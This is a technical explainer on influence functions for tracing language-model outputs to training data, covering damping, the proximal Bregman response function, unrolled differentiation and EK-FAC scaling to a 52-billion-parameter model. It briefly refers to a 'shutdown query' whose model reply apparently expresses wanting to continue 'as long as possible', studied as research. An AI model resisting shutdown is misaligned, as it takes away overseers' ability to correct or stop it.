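K-FAC itself now has a much smaller role in training. *Hamilton-Zero* (2026) uses it to pretrain a network that predicts the lowest-energy states of quantum systems. *Beyond the Matrix Sign* (2026) reuses K-FAC's two factors in an optimizer that accounts for curvature and limits the largest singular value of each update. The optimizer estimates the factors from training labels to save computation, then corrects their overall scale by measuring the Gauss-Newton curvature.

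## What an influence estimate means for a deep network

Deep networks usually violate the assumptions of the 2017 derivation. When a network has more parameters than training examples, many settings can fit the data equally well, so there is no single minimum. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss can curve downward in some directions. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the standard fixes, which make the curvature matrix invertible, also shift the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect.

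### A direction that the data leave free

Suppose a model predicts $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ and has one training point, whose target is 2. The loss $\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2-2)^2$ fixes only the sum of the parameters, and its Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalue is 2 in the direction $(1,1)$ and 0 in the direction $(1,-1)$, so $H$ has no inverse. Damping makes the calculation possible. Now add a second example with a small weight and the gradient $(1,0)$, which pushes on $\theta_1$ alone. Multiplying this gradient by the damped inverse gives:

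| Damping $\lambda$ | $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}(1,0)$ | Sum of the two entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (5.2, −4.8) | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | (50.2, −49.8) | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | (500.2, −499.8) | 0.50 |

The old prediction depends only on the sum, so the damping hardly affects the estimated influence on it. For a query that depends on $\theta_1$ alone, the estimated influence grows about tenfold each time the damping shrinks tenfold.

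In a real network, a training example usually constrains the parameters at least slightly in the directions in which it pushes them. If no other example constrains such a direction, the curvature there is on the order of $1/N$. With a million examples, that is about a thousand times smaller than a damping of 0.001, so the damping largely determines the influence estimate.

When there are many minima, the effect of deleting a training point also depends on where retraining starts. Suppose fitting a second training point requires $\theta_1$ to be 3, so the fitted parameters are $(3,-1)$. Deleting that point and continuing training changes nothing, because $(3,-1)$ still fits the remaining point. Retraining from $(0,0)$ by gradient descent instead moves both parameters equally and ends at $(1,1)$. Deleting the point therefore lowers $\theta_1$ by 0 in the first case and by 2 in the second. The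 influence formula gives 0, because the model fits the deleted point perfectly and the gradient of that point's loss is zero.

### Tests against retraining

Koh and Liang had reported that influence estimates agreed well with retraining for one small convolutional network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this held for other networks. They started with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the rank correlation between influence estimates and retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. An approximate solver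 did only slightly worse than the exact Hessian, so approximation was not the main cause of the low correlations.

They then tested larger image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss. They deleted the 40 most influential training images one at a time, and after each deletion continued training from the existing parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. The table shows the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, from the smallest to the deepest.

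| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Correlations were generally lower for deeper networks, but the effect of weight decay was less consistent. For the highest-loss test image in CIFAR-10, training without weight decay cut LeNet's correlation from 0.69 to 0.09 but raised ResNet-18's from 0.42 to 0.69. Each figure comes from a single test image, and in a separate experiment with the small CNN, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. They were much lower for training images with little estimated influence.

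On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations for a ResNet-50 were below 0.15 for both test images. However, retraining is a doubtful standard at this scale. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes through the data without deleting anything, the loss on one of the test images changed by 0.68. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million.

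*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined these experiments and the metrics and procedures used to validate influence estimates. Doubts about single deletions also apply to other attribution methods. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, every method's correlation with retraining was much lower when only one example was removed than when a larger group was.

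### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke the disagreement into five parts. They started with full retraining and changed one thing at a time until they arrived at the influence estimate:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random parameters and retraining from the trained ones.
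- The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$ for moving away from the trained parameters $\theta^s$.
- The non-convergence gap arises when the original training stopped early. Further training then improves the fit to all the remaining examples as well as responding to the deletion.
- The linearization error comes from treating the response to a change of weight as a straight line.
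- The solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product approximately.

The five numbers from the 2017 section (1, 2, 3, 4 and 10) illustrate the non-convergence gap. Their mean is 4, but suppose training stops at $\theta = 3$. Deleting the 10 and continuing to train moves $\theta$ to 2.5, an apparent effect of −0.5. Continuing to train with the 10 included would have moved $\theta$ to 4, so the deletion made a difference of −1.5, most of which was offset by the +1 from additional training. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of additional training as a nuisance, and argue that influence functions are more useful than leave-one-out retraining insofar as they exclude it.

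They measured each part as the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training data, and repeated this for 20 randomly chosen deletions. The scales differ between tasks, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
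| Two-layer network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The linearization and solver errors are very small in most rows. In relative terms, they are largest for the transformer, the study's only language model, whose linearization error is about a sixth of the proximity gap. This model trained for only ten passes through the data because it soon began to overfit. Non-convergence was its largest source of disagreement.

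More weight decay reduced all five parts. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but increased the proximity gap. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearization error.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues then looked for a quantity that influence functions do approximate. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the parameters that minimize

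$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(o_i(\theta),\, o_i(\theta^s)\big) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

where $o_i(\theta)$ is the network's output on training example $i$ and $\varepsilon$ is the extra weight on example $z$ (again $-1/N$ for removal).

The first term keeps the network's outputs close to their present values. It replaces the training loss with a Bregman divergence, which is the loss minus its straight-line approximation at the current output:

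$$D_i(o, o^s) = L_i(o) - L_i(o^s) - \nabla L_i(o^s)^\top (o - o^s).$$

For squared error, this is half the squared distance between the old and new outputs. For a language model's cross-entropy loss, it is the KL divergence from the old predictions to the new ones. The correct label cancels out in both cases, so fitting the other training examples better does not reduce either quantity. The current parameters $\theta^s$ are therefore optimal when $\varepsilon = 0$, even if training stopped early.

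The second term raises or lowers the weight on example $z$. When $\varepsilon$ is negative, it favors parameters that do worse on that example. The third term is the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters themselves close to $\theta^s$.

In the five-number example stopped at 3, the PBRF without damping minimizes $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2 - \tfrac15\cdot\tfrac12(\theta-10)^2$, which has its minimum at 1.25, a shift of −1.75. The influence formula predicts −1.4, and the gap is the linearization error described in the 2017 section. Both shifts have the right sign and roughly the right size, whereas training for longer without the 10 gives a shift of −0.5.

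The damped Gauss-Newton matrix follows from the first term. The divergence and its slope are both zero at the current outputs, so for a small parameter change $\delta$ only a quadratic remains. If $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of output $i$ with respect to the parameters, then $o_i$ changes by about $J_i\delta$, and the average divergence is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N \delta^\top J_i^\top \frac{\partial^2 L_i}{\partial o^2} J_i\,\delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta.$$

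Writing $g$ for the gradient of the loss on $z$, the whole objective becomes $\tfrac12\delta^\top(G+\lambda I)\delta + \varepsilon g^\top\delta$, which has its minimum at

$$\delta = -\varepsilon\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g.$$

This is the influence formula with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. The PBRF compares the network's outputs with its own current outputs, so the prediction errors that separate $G$ from the full Hessian are zero, and $G$ is the exact curvature. This makes $G$ the right matrix for the PBRF rather than an approximation, even when training has not converged.

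Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with three computed alternatives, using the change in test loss after deleting random MNIST images. The table gives Pearson correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
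| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The agreement in ranking was sometimes weaker. For LeNet, the rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52.

### A rescue or a different question

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not necessarily fragile and that they accurately estimate a different quantity from the one usually assumed. Some of this accuracy follows from the definition, because the influence estimate is the derivative of the PBRF at $\varepsilon = 0$. A high correlation confirms that a linear approximation is adequate for one deletion and that the solver works. Researchers can use the correlation to compare approximations to the curvature, but it does not show that the PBRF is worth knowing.

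Their account also only partly explains the earlier failures. Basu and colleagues had retrained from the trained parameters, so the warm-start gap cannot explain their low correlations. Damping and unfinished training are the likely causes, since the estimates for the Iris network were worse when it needed damping, and the ImageNet losses were still changing when training stopped.

The two groups also disagree about whether retraining from scratch gives similar results to retraining from the trained parameters. Basu and colleagues found that it does, whereas Bae and colleagues measured a large difference. The later study also did not find a strong relationship with depth. The choice of examples may account for some of the disagreement about correlations. Basu and colleagues mostly deleted highly influential images, while Bae and colleagues deleted random ones, whose effects are probably smaller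 and harder to separate from noise.

Another experiment by Bae and colleagues is more persuasive because it uses actual retraining. They continued training twice, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and took the difference between the resulting parameters, which cancels much of the effect of training for longer. On four small datasets, the changes in test loss had correlations of 0.52 to 0.92 with the influence estimates, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 when they used only the run without the example. Influence estimates therefore contain information about what happens when an example is removed from further training.

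Influence estimates do not show what would have happened if the model had never seen an example. Learning a passage and then being pushed to do badly on it is different from never learning it. An early passage might lead a network to develop an ability that later passages maintain. The PBRF could assign that early passage almost no influence, even though a network trained without it might have turned out differently. For the shutdown query, an influence estimate therefore gives evidence about which sequences support the reply in the finished model, and only indirect evidence about how the model came to produce it.

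Many uses don't require the full history. For example, Bae and colleagues found that both the PBRF and influence functions helped locate mislabelled MNIST images. For language models, influence functions are perhaps best seen as a way to form hypotheses about which changes to the training data would change a behaviour. Retraining can then test them. When the first large-scale results appeared in 2023, there was little outside evidence for such predictions beyond reasonable-looking lists of examples and success at finding wrong labels. Later experiments confirmed one prediction, that models often fail to reverse a fact they have learned in one order.

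If influence estimates reliably predicted the effects of changing the training data, they could help developers choose examples for adversarial training, which teaches a model to handle inputs designed to make it misbehave. The estimates can also be split by layer, so they might suggest which weights to freeze during fine-tuning or help researchers work out what different parts of a network do. These uses are speculative, and more efficient adversarial training might matter less for the largest models if scale alone brings most of the improvement.

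The PBRF also has a loose Bayesian interpretation. The damping penalty resembles a Gaussian prior centred on the trained parameters, and the reweighted example is new evidence. A larger $\lambda$ means more confidence in the trained parameters, which is why the answer in the two-parameter example depends on $\lambda$. The interpretation does not determine which value to use.

### Differentiating through training

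Another response is to keep the original question about training and drop the assumption that training reached a minimum. Unrolled differentiation gives example $z$ a weight of $1+\varepsilon$ in every training step that uses it, then asks how fast the final parameters change with $\varepsilon$. For SGD with step size $\eta_k$ and batches of $B$ examples, the answer after $T$ steps is

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\varepsilon} = -\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \frac{\eta_k n_k}{B}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,g_k.$$

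Here $n_k$ is the number of times $z$ appears in batch $k$, $g_k$ is its gradient at that step, and $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch. Each term in the sum is the parameter change caused by one appearance of the example, carried forward through the rest of training. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, every later step multiplies this change by 0.8, so about 1% of it remains after 20 steps. In a flat direction, where the curvature is zero, the change does not shrink.

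This formula also gives the damping a meaning. Suppose that the example's gradient, the curvature $\sigma$ and the step size $\eta$ stay constant for $K$ steps, and that the example contributes equally to each. The accumulated effect per unit of gradient is then approximately

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

In steep directions this is close to $1/\sigma$, and in flat ones it is close to $\eta K$. A damped inverse $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ has the same limits if $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$. In the two-parameter example, 100 steps of size 0.1 correspond to damping of 0.1 and give $(5.25, -4.75)$, almost exactly the entry in the table. With 1,000 steps, the corresponding damping is 0.01. The two answers therefore differ so much because one corresponds to a short training run and the other to a long one.

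Exact unrolling requires the parameters from every training step. By 2024, the largest model anyone had applied it to had about 300,000 parameters, according to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. That paper introduces SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. SOURCE estimates both from saved checkpoints, using EK-FAC for the curvature. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that SOURCE also assumes the gradients and curvature are independent. An ordinary damped influence function is approximately SOURCE with a single segment.

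SOURCE estimates the average effect over different random batches, so it describes a typical training run. With six checkpoints, it takes about six times as much computation as influence functions using EK-FAC. In tests on models of up to 120 million parameters, it usually predicted the results of retraining better than the alternatives. Its advantage was clearest when training had stopped early or had happened in two stages with different data. In the early-stopping tests, influence functions did worse than TracIn, which uses no curvature.

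Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, define the target more narrowly. The results of ordinary retraining vary with the random initialization and the order of the data, and no attribution to training examples can predict that variation. They therefore fix both and ask how a particular model would have changed if its training data had been different, which they call single-model attribution. Their method, MAGIC, computes the derivative exactly by working backward through the training run, reloading or recomputing earlier states instead of storing them all.

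They tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and retraining a small ResNet with the same initialization and data order. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for MAGIC and about 0.25 for earlier methods. MAGIC also did well in tests with language models. Its predictions were less accurate when 20% of the data was removed, because even an exact derivative describes only small changes. The earlier methods were designed to predict average behaviour over many runs, so a test on one fixed run is harder for them.

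MAGIC also needs a training process whose result changes smoothly with the weights of the examples, and many standard processes don't meet this requirement. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but then the method can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

The main obstacle for large language models is the computation each query requires. For a single query on CIFAR-10, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the model and is much faster than EK-FAC. But MAGIC needs another pass through training for each new query, while EK-FAC can reuse most of its work. Sindlinger and colleagues left SOURCE and MAGIC out of their tests because they scale poorly to many queries. If one pretraining run costs millions of dollars, applying MAGIC to all of pretraining would cost several times that for every reply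 a researcher wanted to explain. A damped influence function needs only the finished model and its training data.

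## How influence estimates were scaled to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest model anyone had analysed with influence functions had 300 million parameters. In August of that year, Grosse and colleagues applied them to four of Anthropic's research models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They scored each training sequence $z$ with the damped formula from the previous section:

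$$I_f(z) \approx -\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top \big(\hat G + \lambda I\big)^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

Here $f$ is the log-probability of the query's completion given its prompt, $\theta^s$ is the finished model's parameter vector, and $\hat G$ is the EK-FAC approximation to the Gauss-Newton Hessian. A positive score means that extra weight on $z$ would make the completion more likely. Grosse and colleagues focused on sequences with positive scores.

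### The procedure

The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit EK-FAC to the model. This takes a lot of computation, but one fit serves every query about that model.
2. For each query, compute the gradient of $f$ and multiply it by the damped inverse of $\hat G$. Call the result $v$.
3. For each candidate training sequence, compute the gradient of its loss, take the inner product with $v$ and reverse the sign.

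As in the 2017 method, only the queries need inverse-Hessian-vector products. EK-FAC computes each one with a few matrix multiplications instead of LiSSA's thousands of iterations.

Grosse and colleagues set each layer's damping to a tenth of that layer's average eigenvalue, so it scales with the curvature and does not depend on the length of the training run.

In his December 2023 talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse recalled that he and his collaborators had initially thought of EK-FAC as "a kind of naive baseline", because such a fast computation seemed unlikely to give accurate results.

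### Fitting EK-FAC to a transformer

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multilayer-perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the vector at each position by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the MLP weights and treated everything else as fixed, including the attention weights and the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model). The MLP weights make up most of a transformer's parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge in them. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed some influence that passes through the other weights.

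EK-FAC can also be applied outside MLP layers. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) fits it to the weights of individual attention heads, treating two of a head's matrices as a single block to preserve the correlations between them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still tracks only MLP layers, using the Kronfluence software package.

The K-FAC derivation assumed that a layer's gradient on one example is a single outer product $ga^\top$. An MLP layer in a transformer uses the same weights at every token, so its gradient on a sequence of $T$ tokens is a sum:

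$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t a_t^\top.$$

The curvature depends on the average square of this sum, and therefore on how strongly the terms are correlated. Suppose that in some direction each of 512 tokens contributes $+1$ or $-1$. If the signs are independent, the average squared sum is 512. If all the tokens in a sequence share the same sign, it is $512^2$, or 262,144. Estimating the curvature from one token at a time gives 1 in both cases, so no single correction factor can fix both estimates.

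Grosse and colleagues expected that in real models, directions related to grammatical roles might be almost independent from token to token, while directions related to a passage's topic would be correlated over long distances. Earlier versions of K-FAC for image and recurrent networks had handled such sums with extra statistical assumptions, but it was not clear that these assumptions held for transformers.

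Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to work around the problem. They computed the two small matrices $A$ and $B$ as if all tokens were independent and took their eigenvectors. They then estimated the eigenvalues from the full gradients, summed over tokens. In the example above, this step would return the correct values of 512 and 262,144. The eigenvectors still come from the calculation that ignores correlations, so EK-FAC can miss correlations that do not align with them.

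The fit uses labels sampled from the model's own predictions, as K-FAC requires, even though the sampled tokens don't match the text that follows. The loss must also be the sum over tokens rather than the more common average, because the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are equal only for the sum.

It is uncertain how much the corrected eigenvalues improve the final rankings. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear improvement in attribution on models of GPT-2's size and used plain K-FAC for their main results. They scored single sentences and compressed the gradients first, so their finding may not carry over to 512-token passages.

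### Memory

EK-FAC is compact compared with the full Hessian but still larger than the model it describes. For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, it stores an $M \times M$ matrix of eigenvectors, a $P \times P$ matrix of eigenvectors and $MP$ eigenvalues. Relative to the layer's $MP$ weights, the additional storage is

$$\frac{M^2 + P^2 + MP}{MP} = \frac{M}{P} + \frac{P}{M} + 1.$$

For a square layer, EK-FAC stores 3 extra numbers per weight. MLP layers commonly expand their input fourfold and then shrink it again, which raises the overhead to $0.25 + 4 + 1 = 5.25$ numbers per weight. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, and EK-FAC stores another 21 million numbers, 16 million of them for the output-side eigenvectors.

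In a standard transformer with a fourfold expansion, the MLP layers hold about two thirds of the weights. With these proportions, EK-FAC would need about 180 billion additional numbers for a model of 52 billion parameters, or some 730 gigabytes at four bytes each. The full Hessian would need about 15 billion times as much storage.

For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues reduced the storage further by cutting $A$ and $B$ into two blocks each and setting the entries between the blocks to zero:

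$$A \approx \begin{pmatrix} A_1 & 0 \\ 0 & A_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B \approx \begin{pmatrix} B_1 & 0 \\ 0 & B_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Splitting each Kronecker factor into two diagonal blocks halves the storage for the eigenvectors and leaves smaller matrices to decompose. For a layer with one side four times as wide as the other, the extra storage falls from 5.25 times the layer's parameter count to about 3.1 times. In a test with five queries on the 810-million-parameter model, this shortcut caused only a slight loss of agreement with full EK-FAC.

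### The gradients of the training sequences

Once EK-FAC had made the inverse products fast to compute, most of the computation went into the training gradients. Calculating a gradient for every sequence in the pretraining corpus takes as much computation as pretraining, and a simple implementation would repeat this for every query. Saving the gradients would not help, because reading one from disk takes longer than computing it again.

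Grosse and colleagues first tried keyword filtering. They used a version of TF-IDF, a standard search technique that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. With their settings, a training sequence's score is the sum of the weights of the tokens it shares with the query. A token that appears in $n$ of $C$ documents has the weight

$$\log\left(\frac{C - n + 0.5}{n + 0.5} + 1\right).$$

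In a collection of a million documents, a token found in half of them has a weight of 0.7, and one found in 100 has a weight of 9.2. Grosse and colleagues kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each query and computed influence only for those.

The filter might exclude sequences that express the same idea as the query in different words, yet these are the most interesting evidence that a model has learned something abstract. If two queries produce different lists, it is also unclear whether the model learned them from different sources or the filter matched different words. In his talk, Grosse called the approach "unworkable" because of this bias.

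Grosse and colleagues still used the filtered results to help decide how large an unfiltered search had to be. Extrapolating from the distribution of the highest scores, they estimated that for most queries they would have to score about 5 million randomly drawn sequences to find ten at least as influential as the filter's top ten. To be safe, they searched at least 10 million, or about 5 billion tokens. That is a little over 1% of a 400-billion-token corpus, so they probably missed sequences more influential than the ones they found.

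Ten million gradients per query would still have been too many. A training sequence's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so one can compute it once, take its inner product with the vectors $v$ of many queries, and then discard it. This method, called query batching, requires holding all of those vectors in memory, and only a few fit at full size.

The solution was to compress the query gradients. A query's gradient, arranged in the shape of a weight matrix, is a sum of one outer product per token, so its rank (the number of outer products needed to build it) cannot exceed the number of tokens in the query. That number is usually far smaller than the dimensions of the matrix. K-FAC's inverse would preserve this property because it only multiplies the gradient by one matrix on each side. EK-FAC divides each entry by its own eigenvalue, which can raise the rank, but Grosse and colleagues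 found that 32 outer products were still enough to approximate the result well.

A layer with 8,000 inputs and 32,000 outputs has 256 million weights. Thirty-two outer products take $32 \times (8{,}000 + 32{,}000)$, or 1.28 million, numbers, 200 times fewer. At that ratio, the vectors for 50 queries on a 52-billion-parameter model would take about 35 gigabytes instead of 7 terabytes. On the largest model, the compressed vectors gave nearly the same influence scores as the full ones.

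The paper suggests that hundreds of compressed queries would fit in memory, though Grosse described batches of about 50. If 50 queries share 10 million training gradients, that works out to 200,000 gradients per query. This is 20 times as many as keyword filtering requires, but one-fiftieth as many as a separate search for each query would require.

Batching is inconvenient for exploratory work because each new query after the search requires computing the training gradients again. Sindlinger and colleagues instead compress the training gradients by projecting them onto random directions, then store them for reuse with any later query. Grosse and colleagues had suspected that low-dimensional projections might not work well, since multiplying by the inverse curvature makes most directions roughly equally important. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*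 has since reported a search through more than 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, without sampling or filtering the corpus. The method combines several techniques, including a different approximation to the Hessian.

### Splitting influence by layer and token

K-FAC and EK-FAC ignore curvature between layers, so the influence of a sequence is a sum of separate contributions from each layer. The gradient within a layer is itself a sum over tokens, which allows a further split:

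$$I_f(z) \approx -\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} \nabla_\ell f^\top \big(\hat G_\ell + \lambda_\ell I\big)^{-1} r_{\ell,t},$$

where $\nabla_\ell f$ is the query gradient in layer $\ell$ and $r_{\ell,t}$ is the part of the training gradient that arises in that layer at token $t$. The result is a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token. The layer totals suggest where in the network the model stores what it learned from the sequence. The token totals can show that one sentence in a long passage accounts for most of its influence.

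A token's total, however, measures the change to the weights at that token's position, not the effect of the token itself. That change depends on the inputs $a_t$ and the output gradients $g_t$ at the position. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens into $a_t$, and $g_t$ reflects errors in predicting later ones. For example, if the network stores a sentence's meaning at its full stop, the full stop may receive a high score even though it contributes little itself. The highlighting also appears one token early, because the model predicts each token from the position before it. In a passage about "President George Washington", the word "President" is highlighted because the model is predicting "George" there.

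The signs are even harder to interpret. Suppose one token contributes $+3$ and another $-2$, for a total of $+1$. Deleting the second token would not necessarily raise the total to $+3$, because the deletion would also change the inputs and output gradients at other positions. Grosse and colleagues found the totals useful for locating the influential part of a sequence, but learned very little from whether individual tokens were positive or negative.

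They also tried asking directly what would happen if one erased a token. Each token serves both as something to predict and as context for later predictions, so they measured these roles separately. For a token as a prediction target, erasing it means dropping its term from the loss. Its influence is then

$$\frac{\log p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1};\, \theta^s + \alpha v) - \log p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1};\, \theta^s)}{\alpha}$$

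for a small number $\alpha$. In other words, move the model slightly in the direction that makes the query's completion more likely, and see which training tokens also become more likely. Running the model once with the original parameters and once with the shifted ones gives the answer for every token in the sequence. For a token as context, they measured the effect of scaling down its embedding, which takes two backward passes. They regarded this as a less satisfactory definition of erasing a token.

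One query for the 52-billion-parameter model paired the prompt "Water is composed of" with the completion "hydrogen and oxygen". In the most influential sequence, the simple method highlighted the word "of". The erasure methods highlighted "water" as context and "hydrogen" as a prediction target, which makes much more sense.

Grosse and colleagues also used the token scores to filter their examples, because sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query. For each sequence, they divided the square root of the sum of squared token scores by the sum of their absolute values, and marked the sequence as spurious if the result exceeded 2/3. This ratio is 1 if a single token has all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally and 0.58 if three do. Unless they say otherwise, the top sequence they show for a query is the highest-ranked one that passed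 this check, so the examples shown probably look more relevant than the raw ranking would. They don't know whether the excluded sequences are errors of the method or real influences.

### Tests against the PBRF

Retraining these models without individual sequences was infeasible, so Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the quantity that damped influence functions approximate. They began with networks small enough for them to compute the PBRF accurately. These were a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and simple networks with two hidden layers, trained on two regression datasets, a set of handwritten digits and a set of clothing images. For each, they picked a random test example, estimated the influence of 500 random training examples on its loss, and calculated the correlation between these estimates and the PBRF. They repeated this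 ten times with different test examples and averaged the correlations.

They ran a similar test on the 810-million-parameter language model with five queries, including the shutdown request and a question about how to measure inflation. At this size they could only approximate the PBRF, by running many steps of the Adam optimizer on its objective.

Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with LiSSA and with a plain inner product of the two gradients, which leaves out the curvature. In every test, EK-FAC and LiSSA both agreed with the PBRF better than the plain product did, and EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA. They describe EK-FAC as orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA for ten measurements, including the time to fit it, though in their conclusion they claim at least one order of magnitude. The speed advantage grows with the number of queries.

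The curvature also visibly changed the rankings. Grosse and colleagues scored 100,000 training sequences for the 810-million-parameter model with and without it. For the inflation query, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 sequences contained "inflation", "measure" or "consumer price index", compared with 10 for the plain product. For the shutdown query, EK-FAC's top sequence was a talk about Spartan warriors that shared the phrase "as long as possible" with the reply, while the plain product's was instructions for a craft project. Shared words are a crude sign of relevance, but they are enough to show that the plain product performed badly here. In the 2021 tests on mislabelled digits, by contrast, the best method used no curvature.

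These results show that EK-FAC is a good substitute for the exact calculation. Grosse and colleagues say they did not examine how well the PBRF captures what happens in training.

The comparison also used 500 random training sequences, so its correlation mostly reflects ordinary ones, while the analysis relies on the few highest scores among 10 million. A random draw of 500 would include one of the top 1,000 only about once in 20 tries. A method could therefore do well in the comparison and still rank the wrong sequences highest. The comparison covered models only up to 810 million parameters, which left out the three larger ones, including the one that needed the two-block shortcut and produced the most striking examples.

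EK-FAC is so fast that more computation can be spent on accuracy. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, by a group that includes Bae and Grosse, uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver instead of using EK-FAC's result as the final answer. But even an exact solution would have the limits of the formula. The Gauss-Newton matrix approximates the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, so it can't represent learning that requires several weight matrices to change together. Grosse and colleagues give the example of induction heads, attention circuits that continue a pattern by copying from earlier in the text.

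## What influence analysis has found in language models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues searched for the training sequences behind many kinds of completion, including one-line facts (such as the composition of water), computer code, arithmetic problems and conversations in which an assistant talked like a dangerous machine. They wanted to know how many sequences contributed to each completion and what those sequences had in common with it. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters and was far smaller than the best models of that time.

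### How many sequences contribute

If a model copied a reply from a single source, one or two sequences should score much higher than all the others. Instead, the scores declined smoothly. For each query, Grosse and colleagues took the 500 highest scores from a sample of about 5 million sequences. For most queries a power law fitted these scores better than the alternatives they tried. In a power law, the density of sequences with score $x$ is proportional to

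$$x^{-\alpha}.$$

For the shutdown query, $\alpha$ was 2.28. Each doubling of the score then leaves about 41% as many sequences above it, however high the score already is. A search ten times as large should typically find a top score about six times as high. (These figures treat $\alpha$ as the exponent of the density. The formula printed in the paper implies a different convention, but its statement that the variance is infinite fits this one.)

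A small share of the training sequences has much of the influence. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. This measure is crude because it ignores negative scores. If many sequences raise or lower the probability more or less at random, their effects largely cancel, but the total includes only the increases. The true concentration may therefore be higher.

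Even so, no single sequence contributed much. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the sequence would raise the log-probability of the completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by 2.7. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a sequence that scored above 1. If a model gives a completion a probability of one in a million, its log-probability is −13.8, while a hundred sequences with scores of 0.1 would add up to only 10. The researchers concluded that the completions drew on many sequences together.

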